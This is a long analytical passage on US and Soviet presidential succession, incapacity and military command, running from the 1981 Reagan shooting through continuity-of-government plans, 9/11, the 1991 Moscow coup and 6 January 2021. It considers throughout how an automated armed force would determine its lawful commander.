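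Shortly afterwards Larry Speakes, the deputy press secretary, returned from the hospital and went straight to the cameras without knowing what the group downstairs had been doing. A reporter asked who was running the government, and he said he could not answer. Haig hurried up to the press room to repair the damage, and his press conference began at 4:14 (Brownell 2022, *The Executive Branch's Longstanding Embrace of Legislative Succession to the Presidency*). Asked who was making the decisions, Haig replied that constitutionally the order was the president, the vice president and the secretary of state, and that Reagan could transfer power to Bush if he decided to. "As of now, I am in control here, in the White House," Haig said. He said he would be in control until Bush returned and would check with him if anything came up.

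Haig's answer misstated the line of succession. Speaker Tip O'Neill and Thurmond both came before him, and an act of Congress, not the Constitution, sets the order below the vice president. Haig had telephoned O'Neill at 3:55, nineteen minutes before omitting him from the list. He also misstated the chain of command, which runs through Weinberger. He was right that only a decision to transfer power would put Bush in charge.

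In his 1984 memoir, *Caveat*, Haig admitted to "a poor choice of words" and said he should have used "traditionally" or "administratively" instead of "constitutionally". He said he had meant only that he was the senior cabinet officer present during the few hours before Bush's return. He also insisted that he knew the law of succession by heart, having dealt with the question as Richard Nixon's chief of staff, when first the vice president and then the president seemed likely to leave office.

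Some evidence suggests that Haig was not claiming to be next in line for the presidency. Reagan's aides at the hospital had chosen him as their contact at the White House, and he told reporters that he was in control "in the White House", pending Bush's return. Later that afternoon, Allen's recorder picked up Haig saying on the telephone that he had not meant succession: "My God, I know the pecking order." Haig's second memoir, about his earlier career, correctly puts the Speaker next in line after a vice president.

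The defence explains "in control here" fairly well, but it doesn't account for the order of succession Haig listed. He had already used "constitutionally" in the Situation Room, where no reporters were pressing him, so it was hardly a slip made under questioning. Brownell recounts that when Haig returned from the press room, he asked Fielding whether his account of the succession was right, and Fielding answered, "No, Al, it isn't." Haig later conceded the point. Even if the defence is entirely true, being the senior cabinet officer in a room entitles a person to run the meeting but gives him no power over the armed forces.

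Haig's colleagues were scathing. Regan remembered asking whether Haig was mad, and President Reagan later wrote that the claim had no legal basis. That evening Speakes stood beside Bush and gave reporters the correct order of succession. One reporter still asked what precautions the White House was taking against a coup by Haig.

Historians have been a little kinder to Haig. McCormick and Evans, in *Policy Roundtable*, a collection of essays on his time as secretary of state, call the gaffe "more ironic than Machiavellian", because he may have wanted control but plainly did not know how to secure it. They accept that he was abrasive and hungry for power, but point out that he was well qualified for the job and more willing than most of his colleagues to negotiate with the Soviet Union. Brownell thinks Haig's statement conflated four separate matters: succession, military command, seniority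 in the cabinet and the running of the Situation Room.

The tapes suggest that Haig was more likely confused than trying to seize power. Before he claimed to be in control, he had been asking Fielding how a transfer to Bush would work and whether anyone had looked up Eisenhower's precedent. He also told the country that he would check with the vice president, which a man planning to seize power would be unlikely to do. His claim would have been the easiest problem of the day for an automated force, because an order from Haig as commander in chief would have failed a check against either list as long as O'Neill, Thurmond and Weinberger were alive and well.

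### The papers that nobody signed

About a month before the shooting, Theodore Olson asked a young lawyer, Cass Sunstein, to become an expert on the Twenty-Fifth Amendment. Olson ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows. Sunstein recalls in *The 25th Amendment* that on the afternoon of 30 March Olson took him into a hallway and whispered that Reagan was in worse shape than the public knew. Sunstein then typed two declarations of inability on a manual typewriter, because the matter was too secret for a secretary. One was for Reagan to sign, if he could, and the other had blank lines for Bush and the cabinet. A messenger took them to the White House in a sealed envelope.

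On the second tape Haig asks what happened to "the letter". Someone tells him that Richard Darman, a presidential aide, has it and will keep it, as James Baker, the chief of staff, wanted. The letter was probably one of the transfer papers, though the transcript does not identify it.

By then Reagan could not sign anything, so only a Section 4 declaration by Bush and the department heads could transfer power to Bush. He needed the agreement of seven of the thirteen department heads. At least five were in the Situation Room: Haig, Weinberger, Regan, Attorney General William French Smith and Drew Lewis, the secretary of transportation. The rest of the cabinet was on standby, and Bush could have agreed by secure message. The group could probably have completed a declaration before Reagan left the operating table.

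They chose to wait, and the Reagan Library's *Transcripts of 3/30/81 Recording (Tape 3)* contains most of their reasons. Soon after six, Baker reported that the surgeons had removed the bullet and that the prognosis was good. He expected Reagan to be able to make a decision by the next morning. He was also confident that Reagan would not want the matter "blown up", so the less anyone said about succession and incapacity, the better. Somebody had already told those present not to discuss a transfer of authority, saying that press speculation about it would be the worst thing that could happen.

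They also worried about how a transfer would look. The stock market had closed early, and Regan wanted something reassuring to say before it reopened at ten the next morning. One of them thought this would be a good moment for the Soviet Union to move against Poland, where strikes were threatening the communist government. The staff cancelled a simulated missile attack planned for the next day and a presidential succession exercise. When O'Neill asked for Secret Service protection, they decided to be vague and answer him in the morning, although he was next in line after Bush.

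One speaker, whom the others called Bill and who was probably Smith, the attorney general, objected that a president could not give up some of his powers and keep the rest: "He is the President or he isn't." He said that there were two procedures, that everybody ought to know them, and that however gruesome the subject was, "we have to think about it". Haig thought that they were already in good order on this and should leave it to Baker and Meese.

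They worried most about a dairy bill, which would lapse unless Reagan signed it the next day. They considered having him authorise someone else to sign it, or using the White House signature machine once he had approved. Someone pointed out that Congress could pass the bill again. Nobody in this discussion mentioned that the country might need a commander in chief before morning.

Baker's argument was reasonable by the time he made it, because Reagan was nearly out of surgery and a declaration would have alarmed people to cover a few more hours. The argument is much weaker for the period around half past four, when the surgeons had opened Reagan's abdomen, failed to find the bullet and started on his chest, and Weinberger was still not sure that the shooting was an isolated incident. A transfer would have been most useful then, but Reagan, the only person who could have made one alone, was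 unconscious.

Earlier presidents had gone under anaesthetic without handing over power. In 1893 Grover Cleveland had two operations for cancer of the mouth aboard a friend's yacht and did not tell his vice president. Lyndon Johnson was under anaesthetic for three or four hours in October 1965. But both men had their operations before the Twenty-fifth Amendment existed.

### The Justice Department's opinion

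Four days after the shooting, Olson sent Smith the Office of Legal Counsel memorandum *Presidential Succession and Delegation in Case of Disability* (1981). It confirms that a vice president becomes acting president during a disability only through one of the amendment's written declarations, so an operation does not transfer power by itself.

Most of the opinion concerns delegation, in which a president keeps his office but lets a subordinate use some of his powers. Presidents may generally delegate powers that Congress gave them by statute, but not those that the Constitution gives them personally, which include granting pardons, signing or vetoing bills and acting as commander in chief. Olson relied on an 1855 attorney general's opinion, which held that the president "and he alone" is supreme commander. On this view, Reagan could not have handed the dairy bill to Bush to sign, as someone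 in the Situation Room had proposed.

A president can't delegate command of the military, but he may make "formal or informal arrangements" with his subordinates so that the chain of command works quickly in a crisis. Other officers may also make military decisions when an emergency demands an immediate response. These provisions are probably the best legal basis for what Weinberger did. If Meese was reaffirming an arrangement that Reagan had made while he was well, Weinberger could act under it, although ultimate command stayed with Reagan. A programmer would struggle to encode the difference between an arrangement and a delegation of command, particularly since an arrangement can be informal and leave no written record to check.

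The opinion also holds that a president can delegate only if he can consciously decide to do so. Once the anaesthetic took effect, Reagan could not have given Weinberger any new authority, and neither Meese nor Baker could have done so for him. If a president remains in that condition "for a substantial period of time", the opinion considers it desirable to start the amendment's procedures. It does not define that period, but a few hours might well fall short, which gives Baker's decision some support after the fact.

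A footnote suggests that a president might get round the problem by delegating powers in advance, to take effect when his doctor certifies that he is temporarily incapable of a conscious decision. A program could check for a doctor's certificate far more easily than for a state of mind. But the opinion warns against using advance delegation to defeat the purpose of the amendment, and it could not cover supreme command, which no president may delegate.

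### Three moments

| Time | Commander in chief in law | Who was directing the forces | Result of applying the rules literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3:30, when Meese calls | Reagan, wounded | Weinberger, according to Meese | Reagan, because nobody has sent a declaration |
| 4:14, when Haig speaks to the press | Reagan, under anaesthetic | Weinberger, through General Jones | Reagan, and an order from Haig is invalid |
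| About 7:00, when Bush reaches the White House | Reagan, just out of surgery | Weinberger, who then briefs Bush | Reagan, because Bush is still only vice president |

The literal result, that Reagan was still president, is legally correct every time, but at 4:14 it was useless because he could not hear a question or give an order. An automated force could have accepted Weinberger's instruction to move the bomber crews, since the secretary of defense can give such routine orders. It would have had to wait for Reagan to wake up for anything that needed the president's own decision, unless standing orders like Johnson's were still in force and covered a president who was alive and in a known hospital.

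Bush's arrival improved matters for the people in the room. Weinberger briefed him much as he would have briefed a president, covering the 249 bomber crew on the higher footing, eight command-and-control crews and the positions of the submarines. If Bush had then ordered the bombers into the air, the officers receiving the order would very probably have obeyed him. A program that applied the amendment literally would have rejected his orders until he and seven department heads sent the declaration that Sunstein had typed that afternoon.

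## Secret continuity-of-government plans from the 1980s to today

While surgeons operated on Reagan, the officials in the Situation Room could telephone the Speaker and send messages to the vice president. After a nuclear attack on Washington, it might have taken days to find out which successors were alive. Presidents since Truman have prepared for this with continuity-of-government plans, which set out how to keep or replace the national leadership after a catastrophe. Much of their content is secret.

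Nine months before the shooting, Jimmy Carter signed the White House's *Presidential Directive/NSC–58* (1980), one of the few orders on the subject that the public can now read. In it, he called for a presidency that could survive repeated nuclear attacks, command the armed forces, negotiate with the enemy and govern the country afterwards. A new office under the secretary of defense was to support at least five successors by 1984 and at least ten by the late 1980s. Carter also told the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to work out how to find, contact, identify and authenticate successors who had scattered, "as a basis for determining legal succession to the Presidency".

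Carter took the legal order of succession as given and asked his officials to collect the facts it depends on. The 1947 Act does not provide for a roll call of survivors, but FEMA would have supplied one. An automated force could have used the results. It is hard to judge how far the idea got, because the government has released a National Security Council (1980) paper from about the same time, on ways of supporting successors, only with cuts and has withheld one annex entirely.

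### Three teams

The programme changed under Reagan. *The Armageddon Plan*, James Mann's 2004 article for the Atlantic, describes a plan to send three teams from Washington to three different places once a nuclear attack had begun or seemed imminent. Each team was named after a colour and had about fifty officials, an experienced chief of staff and a cabinet member who was ready to become president. If the Soviet Union found and destroyed one team, the next would take over.

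The teams rehearsed at least once a year. Dick Cheney, then a congressman, and Donald Rumsfeld, then the head of a drug company, each led a team because they had run Gerald Ford's White House staff. They left Andrews Air Force Base in the middle of the night for a bunker or a disused military base. Lead-lined trucks carried the communications equipment, and decoy convoys sometimes set out to mislead Soviet satellites. An exercise lasted almost two weeks, but each team served for three or four days and then handed over as if a warhead were about to hit it. Richard Clarke, later the White House's counterterrorism chief, also took part. In ABC News' *The Armageddon Plan* (2004), a Nightline broadcast that followed Mann's article, he remembered spending a week in a tent city in a desert without knowing which state he was in.

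Reagan chose the team leaders himself, but the cabinet members were whoever was available. They included John Block, the secretary of agriculture, and Malcolm Baldrige, the secretary of commerce. Mann thinks that some of them would have been figureheads for a more experienced chief of staff. Software would have accepted an order in Block's name even if Rumsfeld had made the decision, much as it would have accepted whatever Wilson's wife reported as her husband's wishes.

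The new president would also have had to convince allies, the public and Moscow that he was in charge. One suggestion was that he order an American submarine to surface. Clarke explained that the president would tell the adversary what the forces were about to do, and the adversary would then watch them do it. The planners also considered the reverse problem. In one exercise, Clarke's team received messages from a general who falsely claimed to run the Soviet Union.

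Surfacing a submarine shows who controls it but doesn't establish who has the legal right to control it. The demonstration also works only because the crew has already decided to obey. It could not help an automated submarine identify its commander, because the software would have to accept Block as president before the submarine moved.

### Whether the plan set the law aside

Mann's main charge is that the programme let officials ignore the legal order of succession in some circumstances. He told ABC News' *Secret 'Armageddon Plan' in Motion on 9/11* (2004) that neither the Constitution nor any federal law had authorised it. Reagan set it up by secret executive order and did not ask Congress for legislation. Mann's legal point is a good one, because the clause of 1787 lets Congress choose the successors below the vice president and requires it to do so by law, so a president cannot choose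 them by executive order.

Edwin Meese, who joined an exercise in 1986 as attorney general, gave the planners' practical reply on ABC. He asked viewers to imagine that an attack had wiped out everything from Connecticut to Georgia, which would make it hard even to find out whether anyone in the line of succession was left. John Fortier (2003) points out in *President Michael Armacost* that everyone in the line lives and works around Washington.

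The legal successor might also be obscure. Under Fortier's reading of the 1947 Act, Michael Armacost was next in line after the two congressional leaders for five days in January 1989. He was an undersecretary running the State Department until the Senate confirmed James Baker. In a missile attack during those five days, a commander would have needed to know this while the missiles were in flight.

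The accounts disagree about when the secret procedure would have applied. CNN reported on the programme in 1991, and the Los Angeles Times summarised its findings in *U.S. Had Secret Succession List, Network Says*. According to CNN, officials had drawn up a list of extra successors that included Howard Baker, a former Senate majority leader; Jeane Kirkpatrick, the ambassador to the United Nations; and Richard Helms, a former director of the CIA.

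| Account | When the plan would apply | Who would take over |
|---|---|---|
| Carter's directive | After an attack had scattered the successors | The legal successor, once officials had found and authenticated him |
| CNN's report | When every legal successor was incapacitated | Someone from the secret list |
| Mann's article | When finding the next legal successor would take too long | The cabinet member on the first surviving team |

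Legere and Corson worried in 1969 about an attack that left nobody in the line of succession. The plan as CNN described it would have filled that gap without taking command from any legal successor. But Helms had left government, so he was not an "Officer" on any reading of the clause, and even Congress could not have put him in the line.

Mann's version is harder to defend, though not hopeless. Eight people ranked ahead of the secretary of agriculture. If all eight were dead or unable to serve, the 1947 Act would have made Block acting president without a secret order. The planners could have argued that a successor whom nobody can reach is unable to serve, since Bayh had given a breakdown in communications as an example of inability. A secretary of state who was reached a week later could not then have displaced Block, but a Speaker could have.

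One participant told Mann that the planners had considered rebuilding Congress after a nuclear war but decided that "it would be easier to operate without them", because replacing the dead members would take too long and a new Speaker might have a better claim to the presidency than the secretary they had installed. If this is accurate, the planners meant to stop Congress from using a power that the Act gives it, which would be unlawful even under a generous reading of "inability".

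Other insiders described the plan differently. Meese told ABC News that the Speaker and the president pro tempore "were part of the plan". Clarke said the plans all called for a return to three branches of government as soon as Congress had a quorum. Sally Katzen, a budget official in the Clinton administration, thought the programme was "by-the-book". Unlike Mann's participant, all three spoke on the record. But they also had a programme to defend, and Clarke and Katzen may have been describing later versions of it.

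Mann believes the programme ended in the early Clinton years, which is hard to reconcile with Katzen's part in it. The teams' existence is well established, because several people who served on them have confirmed it. The evidence that they would have overridden a living Speaker is much weaker, and probably only the text of Reagan's order could settle the question.

Software applying the 1947 Act would have rejected Block's orders until it had evidence that eight other people were dead or unable to serve, and that evidence might never have come from a ruined city. Having three teams could also have made it unclear who was president. Suppose Block has taken over and his team's radios fail. Baldrige's team assumes that Block is dead and takes command, and then the radios start working again. If Block's silence counts as inability, Baldrige stays in command, because Block cannot bump him. If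 it does not, Block was acting president all along and Baldrige had no authority to give any of his orders.

### 11 September 2001

Officials activated a version of the plan on the morning of 11 September 2001, probably for the first time outside an exercise. According to Clarke, every federal agency had orders to open and staff a headquarters outside Washington as soon as possible. He said in Government Executive's *Agencies implemented “armageddon” plan after 9/11 attacks* (2004) that President George W. Bush's flight to Nebraska, which critics had called timid, was part of the plan. Bush had wanted to come straight back, but the Secret Service and Cheney, by then vice president, kept telling him the system did not work that way.

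Cheney stayed in the bunker under the White House and had House Speaker Dennis Hastert moved to a third location. Nobody needed a secret successor, and keeping the president and the first two people in line apart from one another supported the public line of succession.

Kenneth Duberstein, a former team leader, remembered thinking on September 11, 2001, that the plan was working. Garrett Graff takes the opposite view in The War Zone's *Raven Rock Author Tells Us How Our Government Plans*, an interview about his history of doomsday planning. Some officials trying to leave Washington got stuck in traffic, while others were already travelling and hard to track down. Aboard Air Force One, Bush struggled to stay in touch with anyone on the ground. Graff thinks that planners generally cannot keep a leader safe and in communication at the same time, and the handling of the hijacked airliners supports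 this view.

Before September 11, 2001, air defence commanders understood that only the president or the secretary of defense could order an airliner shot down, but they were more relaxed about lesser steps. When Colonel Robert Marr, who ran the air battle from a command centre in New York State, asked for instructions after the first hijacking, his general told him to launch two fighters and "get authorities later", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sept. 11, Minute by Minute*.

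Cheney gave the order to shoot down hijacked aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Gave Order to Shoot Down Jets* reports that a military aide told him a hijacked aircraft was eighty miles from Washington and asked whether fighters could engage it. Cheney immediately said yes. The staff of the 9/11 Commission placed this between 10:10 and 10:15. A few minutes later, probably between 10:12 and 10:18, the aide returned to report that the aircraft was sixty miles away, and Cheney again said yes. He told the commission's staff that he was relying on a telephone call, made shortly after he entered the bunker at about 9:58, in which Bush had approved the shoot-down policy.

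No log records that call, and the people taking notes beside Cheney did not write it down. According to the commission staff's account, quoted in American RadioWorks' *The Shootdown Order*, deputy chief of staff Joshua Bolten next suggested, after what he called "a quiet moment", that Cheney contact Bush and confirm the order. Bolten said he had not heard any earlier discussion of the subject with the president. Documents do show that Cheney then called Air Force One.

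The first call may still have happened despite the missing record, since people keep poor notes in a crisis and Bolten could easily have missed a short conversation. But the doubt matters because Cheney had no authority of his own to give the order. Bush was conscious and had not signed a declaration under the Twenty-Fifth Amendment, so Cheney was neither acting president nor in the chain of command.

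RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the American government, reported that Cheney had presidential authority because Bush was taking a roundabout route home. No American law transfers power for that reason, and Weinberger had made a similar mistake in 1981 when Bush's father was in the air. In Bunk's *‘We May Have to Shoot Down This Aircraft’*, an oral history, Commander Anthony Barnes says that Cheney was "without question" in charge in the bunker, then adds that he was in charge "of the space", which is closer to the law.

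An automated force applying the rules literally could have treated Cheney's order only as a message from Bush. It would have found no record of Bush's decision until the call to Air Force One, and an airliner covers eighty miles in about ten minutes.

The order came too late to stop the last hijacked airliner, which had crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03. Staff at Marr's command centre were unsure what to do with the order when it reached them. On a recording in PBS's *Day of Horror*, someone announces that the regional commander has cleared them to shoot down aircraft that do not respond. Philip Zelikow, who led the commission's staff, said the commander in the northeast did not pass the order on to his pilots because he was unsure of its ramifications.

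The fighters that had reached Washington from Langley Air Force Base had instructions only to identify an aircraft's type and tail number. Fox News' *Cheney Thought Jets Were Downed* reports that Cheney believed they had already shot down a couple of airliners. Other fighters took off from Andrews Air Force Base with permission to fire, which the Secret Service had relayed outside the military chain of command. The commission found that neither Bush nor Cheney had known about the Andrews fighters. An automated system would have delivered Cheney's order faster and more faithfully than these people did. Their hesitation did no harm and may have prevented some, since none of the aircraft still flying had been hijacked.

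The emergency arrangements of September 11 were still in place in March 2002, when Bush confirmed that officials were living and working in bunkers outside the capital in case terrorists attacked it with a nuclear weapon. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Shadow government in hiding in case of attack* put their number at seventy-five or more.

### What the public can read

The Congressional Research Service (2007) traces the policy through a series of presidential directives. George H. W. Bush issued one titled "Enduring Constitutional Government" in 1992, and Bill Clinton replaced it in October 1998. On 4 May 2007, George W. Bush replaced Clinton's directive with the White House's *Directive on National Continuity Policy* (2007), the fullest publicly available statement of the policy.

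The 2007 directive distinguishes three terms. Continuity of operations means that each agency keeps doing its most important work, if necessary from another site within twelve hours. Continuity of government means that the executive branch as a whole keeps performing the country's essential functions. "Enduring constitutional government" means a "cooperative effort" among all three branches, coordinated by the president, to preserve the constitutional framework and provide for "orderly succession" and an "appropriate transition of leadership".

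The directive does not explain what makes a succession orderly or a transition appropriate. The definition also relies on a president to coordinate the effort, although who holds that office may be in dispute. The president coordinates the other branches only "as a matter of comity", meaning out of mutual respect, so the directive does not oblige Congress or the courts to accept the result.

Two later paragraphs are more useful to a programmer. Paragraph 20 requires officials to carry out the directive consistently with the Constitution's provisions on succession and with the 1947 Act. Under paragraph 21, nothing in the directive affects the military chain of command from the president through the secretary of defense. But paragraph 23 makes classified annexes part of the directive, and a heading in one copy, the White House's *NSPD-51 and HSPD-20*, rates them top secret. Without the annexes,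 an automated force could safely ignore the directive and apply the public law. An annex that named a different successor ought to give way to paragraph 20, but only people with clearance can check whether any annex names one.

Graff calls the plans for enduring constitutional government the most secret of all the continuity plans. He says nobody outside really knows how far they preserve three branches of government. He guesses from public information that they would give special powers to a "rump congress" of perhaps two to eight members until the full Congress could meet again. If such a group could elect a Speaker, the quorum dispute would be even sharper, because most of the country would never have heard of the rule that allowed the election.

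The government also keeps presidential emergency action documents, which are orders, proclamations and messages to Congress drafted in advance for a president to sign. Vice's *Emergency Action Documents Show How the White House Plans for Apocalypse* describes them as ready for an emergency that disrupts normal government. Software could check the signature on one of these documents, but it would first have to identify the president.

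Even less is publicly known about the latest policy, a memorandum called National Continuity Policy that Joe Biden signed on 19 January 2025, his last full day in office. He referred to it in the White House's *Executive Order on the Partial Revocation of Executive Order 13961* (2025), which gave a role to the memorandum's "Restricted Principals Committee" without explaining what the committee does. The memorandum, number 32, is not in the Federation of American Scientists' index of Biden's security memoranda.

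Two months later, in the White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025), Donald Trump gave his national security adviser until mid-September 2025 to review all national continuity policies, including Biden's memorandum, and recommend changes. The White House does not appear to have published a replacement. Directives normally stay in force until a president rescinds or replaces them, so the memorandum may still apply. FEMA's *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024) is public, but it deals with how agencies manage their continuity programmes. An engineer can therefore learn the memorandum's title, date and number and the name of one committee, but not whether the memorandum affects whom the armed forces should obey.

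### A public rule and a secret one

Suppose a secret annex lets the cabinet member on the first surviving team act as president if everyone ahead of him in the line of succession has been silent for an hour. An attack destroys Washington, and an hour later the secretary of agriculture announces that he is in command. The Speaker is alive in her home district, but the telephones are down.

An automated force programmed with the 1947 Act rejects the secretary's claim because it has no evidence that the Speaker is dead or unable to serve. If nobody else makes a claim, it has no commander. A force programmed with the annex obeys the secretary at once, and still obeys him the next morning, after the Speaker has reached a radio, resigned her seat, taken the oath and ordered the forces to stop. If the country has installed the public rule in its bombers and the secret one in its submarines, it now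 has two commanders in chief, each controlling some of its weapons.

Human forces would have faced a milder version of this problem in the 1980s. Officers who knew about Reagan's programme might have followed Block, the secretary of agriculture, while the rest would have wondered why he was giving them orders, but could at least have asked him. For an automated force, somebody would have to resolve the conflict in advance, and the few people cleared to see both rules might never notice that they conflicted.

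Courts and Congress could not easily correct a mistake in the secret rule, because a judge cannot interpret an annex that nobody has brought to court and members of Congress cannot amend a procedure they have never read. Goldstein could point out the mistake about kidnapped presidents in the Clinton White House's contingency plans only because he could read them. If a programmer copied a similar mistake from a classified annex into software, fewer people could catch it.

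There is a serious case for keeping at least some of this secret. Three teams protect the leadership only if the enemy cannot find them, and an enemy that expects to kill everyone in the line of succession has more reason to strike first. Reagan's *US Civil Defense Policy* (White House, 1982) called continuity of government, together with civil defence and secure communications, an essential ingredient of the nuclear deterrent. His administration had good reason to take decapitation seriously because, as Mann notes, its own war strategy included killing the Soviet leadership. Meese thought even most senators should not have known about the programme at the time.

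That argument clearly covers locations, team members and radio frequencies and, less obviously, the rule itself. An enemy who knew that an hour of silence would transfer command could jam communications for an hour and put an inexperienced cabinet secretary in charge, or create two rival presidents. Automated forces would make this worse, because they would react to the silence the same way every time.

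But secrecy about the rule also makes a war harder to end, because an enemy who wants to stop fighting has to know whose promise to stop will bind the other side's forces. Clarke said that some allies could verify an acting president's identity but that, as far as he knew, adversaries could not. A law that both sides could have read beforehand would have served this purpose better than the submarine.

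Carter's directive suggests a better division, in which the places and methods for finding successors can stay secret while the order of succession remains public. Congress could add a public rule on when a missing successor counts as unable to serve and who certifies it. If publishing the exact waiting period would help an enemy, Congress could put that number in a classified annex that some of its members had approved. An automated force would then take the names and their order from the public law and use the secret system only to learn who was alive and able to serve.

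The planners would probably have objected that finding a Speaker in a ruined country could take days, when the forces might need orders within minutes in the war they were planning for. But standing orders like Furtherance already existed to cover the first minutes. If Blair was right that such orders were still in force during Cheney and Rumsfeld's rehearsals, the forces could have responded without a new president, and the teams could have spent longer looking for the legal successor.

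## 1991 to 2026: incapacity that was invented, hidden or argued over

Reagan's planners prepared for a war in which nobody could find the president. In most disputes since then, the leader was alive and somebody knew exactly where he was, but problems came from whoever had to certify his condition.

### Moscow, August 1991

On 18 August 1991 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, was on holiday at Foros in Crimea. He was due back in Moscow the next day for the signing of a treaty that hardliners in his government opposed. A group of them arrived at Foros and pressed him to resign. When he refused, they held him under house arrest.

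Early the next morning the news agency Tass announced Gorbachev's "inability to perform the duties" of president and the transfer of his powers to Vice President Gennady Yanaev, citing paragraph 7 of Article 127 of the Soviet constitution. The full announcement, in The Christian Science Monitor's *Official Report on Gorbachev Dismissal* (1991), gives no reason for the inability and mentions no doctor or parliamentary vote. Another Tass report that morning, carried in the Los Angeles Times' *Yanayev Viewed as More of a Hard-Line Conservative*, added the words "for health reasons".

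Article 127 passed the president's powers to the vice president if the president could not continue, but like the American clause of 1787, it did not name anyone to decide whether he could. Vice President Yanaev signed the decree himself, so he both certified Gorbachev's incapacity and took over his powers. At a news conference, Yanaev described Gorbachev as "very tired" and said he hoped Gorbachev would take office again. An Associated Press report from that day, republished by WTOP (2021), noted that there had been no recent sign of illness.

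Gorbachev, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each had a briefcase for authorising the use of nuclear weapons. Gorbachev's was kept by duty officers who took orders only from him. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin 2004) translates the evidence that prosecutors later collected about them. At 4:32 pm on 18 August 1991, the officers at Foros lost every line except one radio telephone. General Valentin Varennikov, one of the coup plotters, told the senior officer that this was as it should be, that it would last 24 hours and that Gorbachev knew all about it. The next morning, the colonel in charge of the unit in Moscow heard that a rock slide had damaged the cable, but he doubted this because he had already heard about the takeover on the radio.

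The relief crew knew nothing until a border guard colonel lent them a transistor radio and they heard that Gorbachev was too ill to continue. They doubted it, because he was supposed to fly to Moscow that day and nobody had cancelled the flight. But they obeyed the guards and went back to their lodgings. That evening the General Staff flew all the officers to Moscow in the president's aircraft, along with his briefcase, which no longer worked because someone had erased its memory.

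A program that applied Article 127 literally would have put Yanaev in command. It would have had a decree from the vice president citing the correct article and nothing from Gorbachev to contradict it, because the plotters had cut his telephone lines.

According to Tsypkin, citing Blair's research, Soviet procedure provided a spare briefcase for the vice president, to be switched on if the president died or lost office. Only the military could switch it on, and there is no evidence that it did. The commanders of the rocket forces, navy and air force doubted that the coup would succeed. Well-informed sources said the three had agreed to keep the plotters from giving orders to the nuclear forces. Operators in Moscow also disabled the two remaining briefcases, which belonged to Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister and a leading plotter, and General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff.

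The Moscow Times reported that Moiseyev later told an Italian newspaper he had been in complete control of the arsenal and had blocked the politicians out of the system. Tsypkin counts him among the coup's supporters, but the Los Angeles Times (1991) printed a correction saying that nobody had established his support, and Gorbachev denied it when he made Moiseyev defence minister. Whether or not he supported the coup, generals rather than anyone with a claim to be president had practical control of the weapons for about three days. Yuri Maslyukov, who supervised the defence industry, said that the General Staff could still have retaliated without a president's authorisation. Perimeter was also meant to make such retaliation possible.

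A third claimant was Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who declared the coup unconstitutional within hours and placed all Soviet forces on Russian territory under his command. His Decree No. 61, which survives as *Eltsin Voids the Acts of the Putsch* (Eltsin, 1991), reached computer users abroad by email before television networks could report it. Yeltsin was defending the lawful president, but a republic's president had no obvious power to take over the Soviet army, so a program would probably have had to reject his orders as well.

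The coup collapsed on 21 August. The plotters called off an attack on Yeltsin's supporters, largely because too many commanders refused to carry it out, according to The Moscow Times (2019). Tsypkin does not think the nuclear commanders were acting on a reading of the constitution. Yanaev was drunk throughout, and his hands shook on television. The officers could imagine facing Gorbachev's revenge or Yeltsin's anger if they backed him. On 2 September, Senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev about control of the nuclear weapons while Gorbachev was detained, and was not reassured by the answer, according to the National Security Archive (2021).

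An engineer might try to prevent a repeat of the 1991 Soviet coup by having software reject any declaration of inability signed by the person who would take over. That rule would have stopped Yanaev, but it would also block every transfer under Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment, which requires the vice president's signature. Requiring department heads to sign as well might not have helped in Moscow, where the prime minister, the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB were all part of the plot.

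### Washington, January 2021

On 6 January 2021 a crowd of Donald Trump's supporters broke into the Capitol while Vice President Mike Pence was presiding over the electoral vote count. The District of Columbia has no governor, so its National Guard answers to the president, and presidents have long delegated control of it to the secretaries of defense and the army. Christopher Miller, the acting secretary of defense, mobilised the Guard at about 3 pm and approved its deployment to the Capitol at about 4:30 pm. The troops arrived more than an hour later.

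Officials have given conflicting accounts of who ordered the National Guard to the Capitol. During the attack, Trump's press secretary announced that the Guard was on its way at the president's direction. Miller testified that he did not speak to Trump that day and did not need to, because he already had the authority. General Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the House committee investigating the attack that Pence telephoned two or three times and gave Miller explicit orders to get the Guard to the Capitol. Milley added that Trump's chief of staff wanted to counter the impression that the vice president was making all the decisions. Miller remembered his conversation with Pence as an exchange of information and pointed out that a vice president is not in the chain of command.

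Trump later said he had authorised at least 10,000 troops several days beforehand. Milley recalled Trump telling Miller on 3 January to have enough soldiers available to keep the event safe, but Miller testified that he never received an order for 10,000. A person can treat a remark like Trump's as encouragement or as an instruction, but software would have needed a rule for telling them apart, and no statute provides one.

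The Pentagon's inspector general reported that the secretary of the army passed Miller's approval by telephone to the Guard's commander, William Walker, at 4:35. Walker denied receiving that call and said the approval reached him at 5:08.

Miller's account seems the most reliable on the main point. He gave it under oath, it matches the legal arrangement, and no record has surfaced of an order from Trump that afternoon. If Milley's memory is also right, Pence gave orders he had no authority to give, as Cheney may have done in 2001, and Miller gave valid orders to do the same thing. An automated force applying the rules literally would have ignored Pence and moved when Miller approved the deployment.

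The attack led to the most serious demand yet to invoke Section 4. The next day, the Democratic leaders of both houses called on Pence to use it. On 8 January Speaker Nancy Pelosi told her colleagues that she had asked Milley what precautions existed to stop an unstable president from ordering a nuclear strike. On 12 January the House voted 223 to 205 to urge Pence to convene the cabinet and declare Trump unable to serve.

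Pence had already refused in a letter to Pelosi that evening. He argued that the amendment was for incapacity or disability, that using it as punishment would set a terrible precedent, and that the country needed calm in the eight days before Joe Biden's inauguration. Supporters of the resolution replied that Trump had failed in a basic duty by leaving Congress undefended, and that the amendment does not require illness.

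The drafting history supports Pence. According to Feerick, the drafters meant Section 4 to exclude poor judgment and impeachable conduct. The House impeached Trump the following day, but impeachment could not remove him quickly. Kalt's list of likely cases for Section 4 includes a president who is about to do something irreversible. If Pence had expected Trump to order an attack, his letter would have been much less convincing.

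A declaration might also have run into the dispute over acting secretaries. After two cabinet members resigned over the attack, five of the fifteen departments had acting heads by 12 January, Defense and Justice among them. Pence's refusal kept the question from arising, and without his signature a program would have had no declaration to evaluate. Trump remained commander in chief until noon on 20 January.

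### The Pentagon, January 2024

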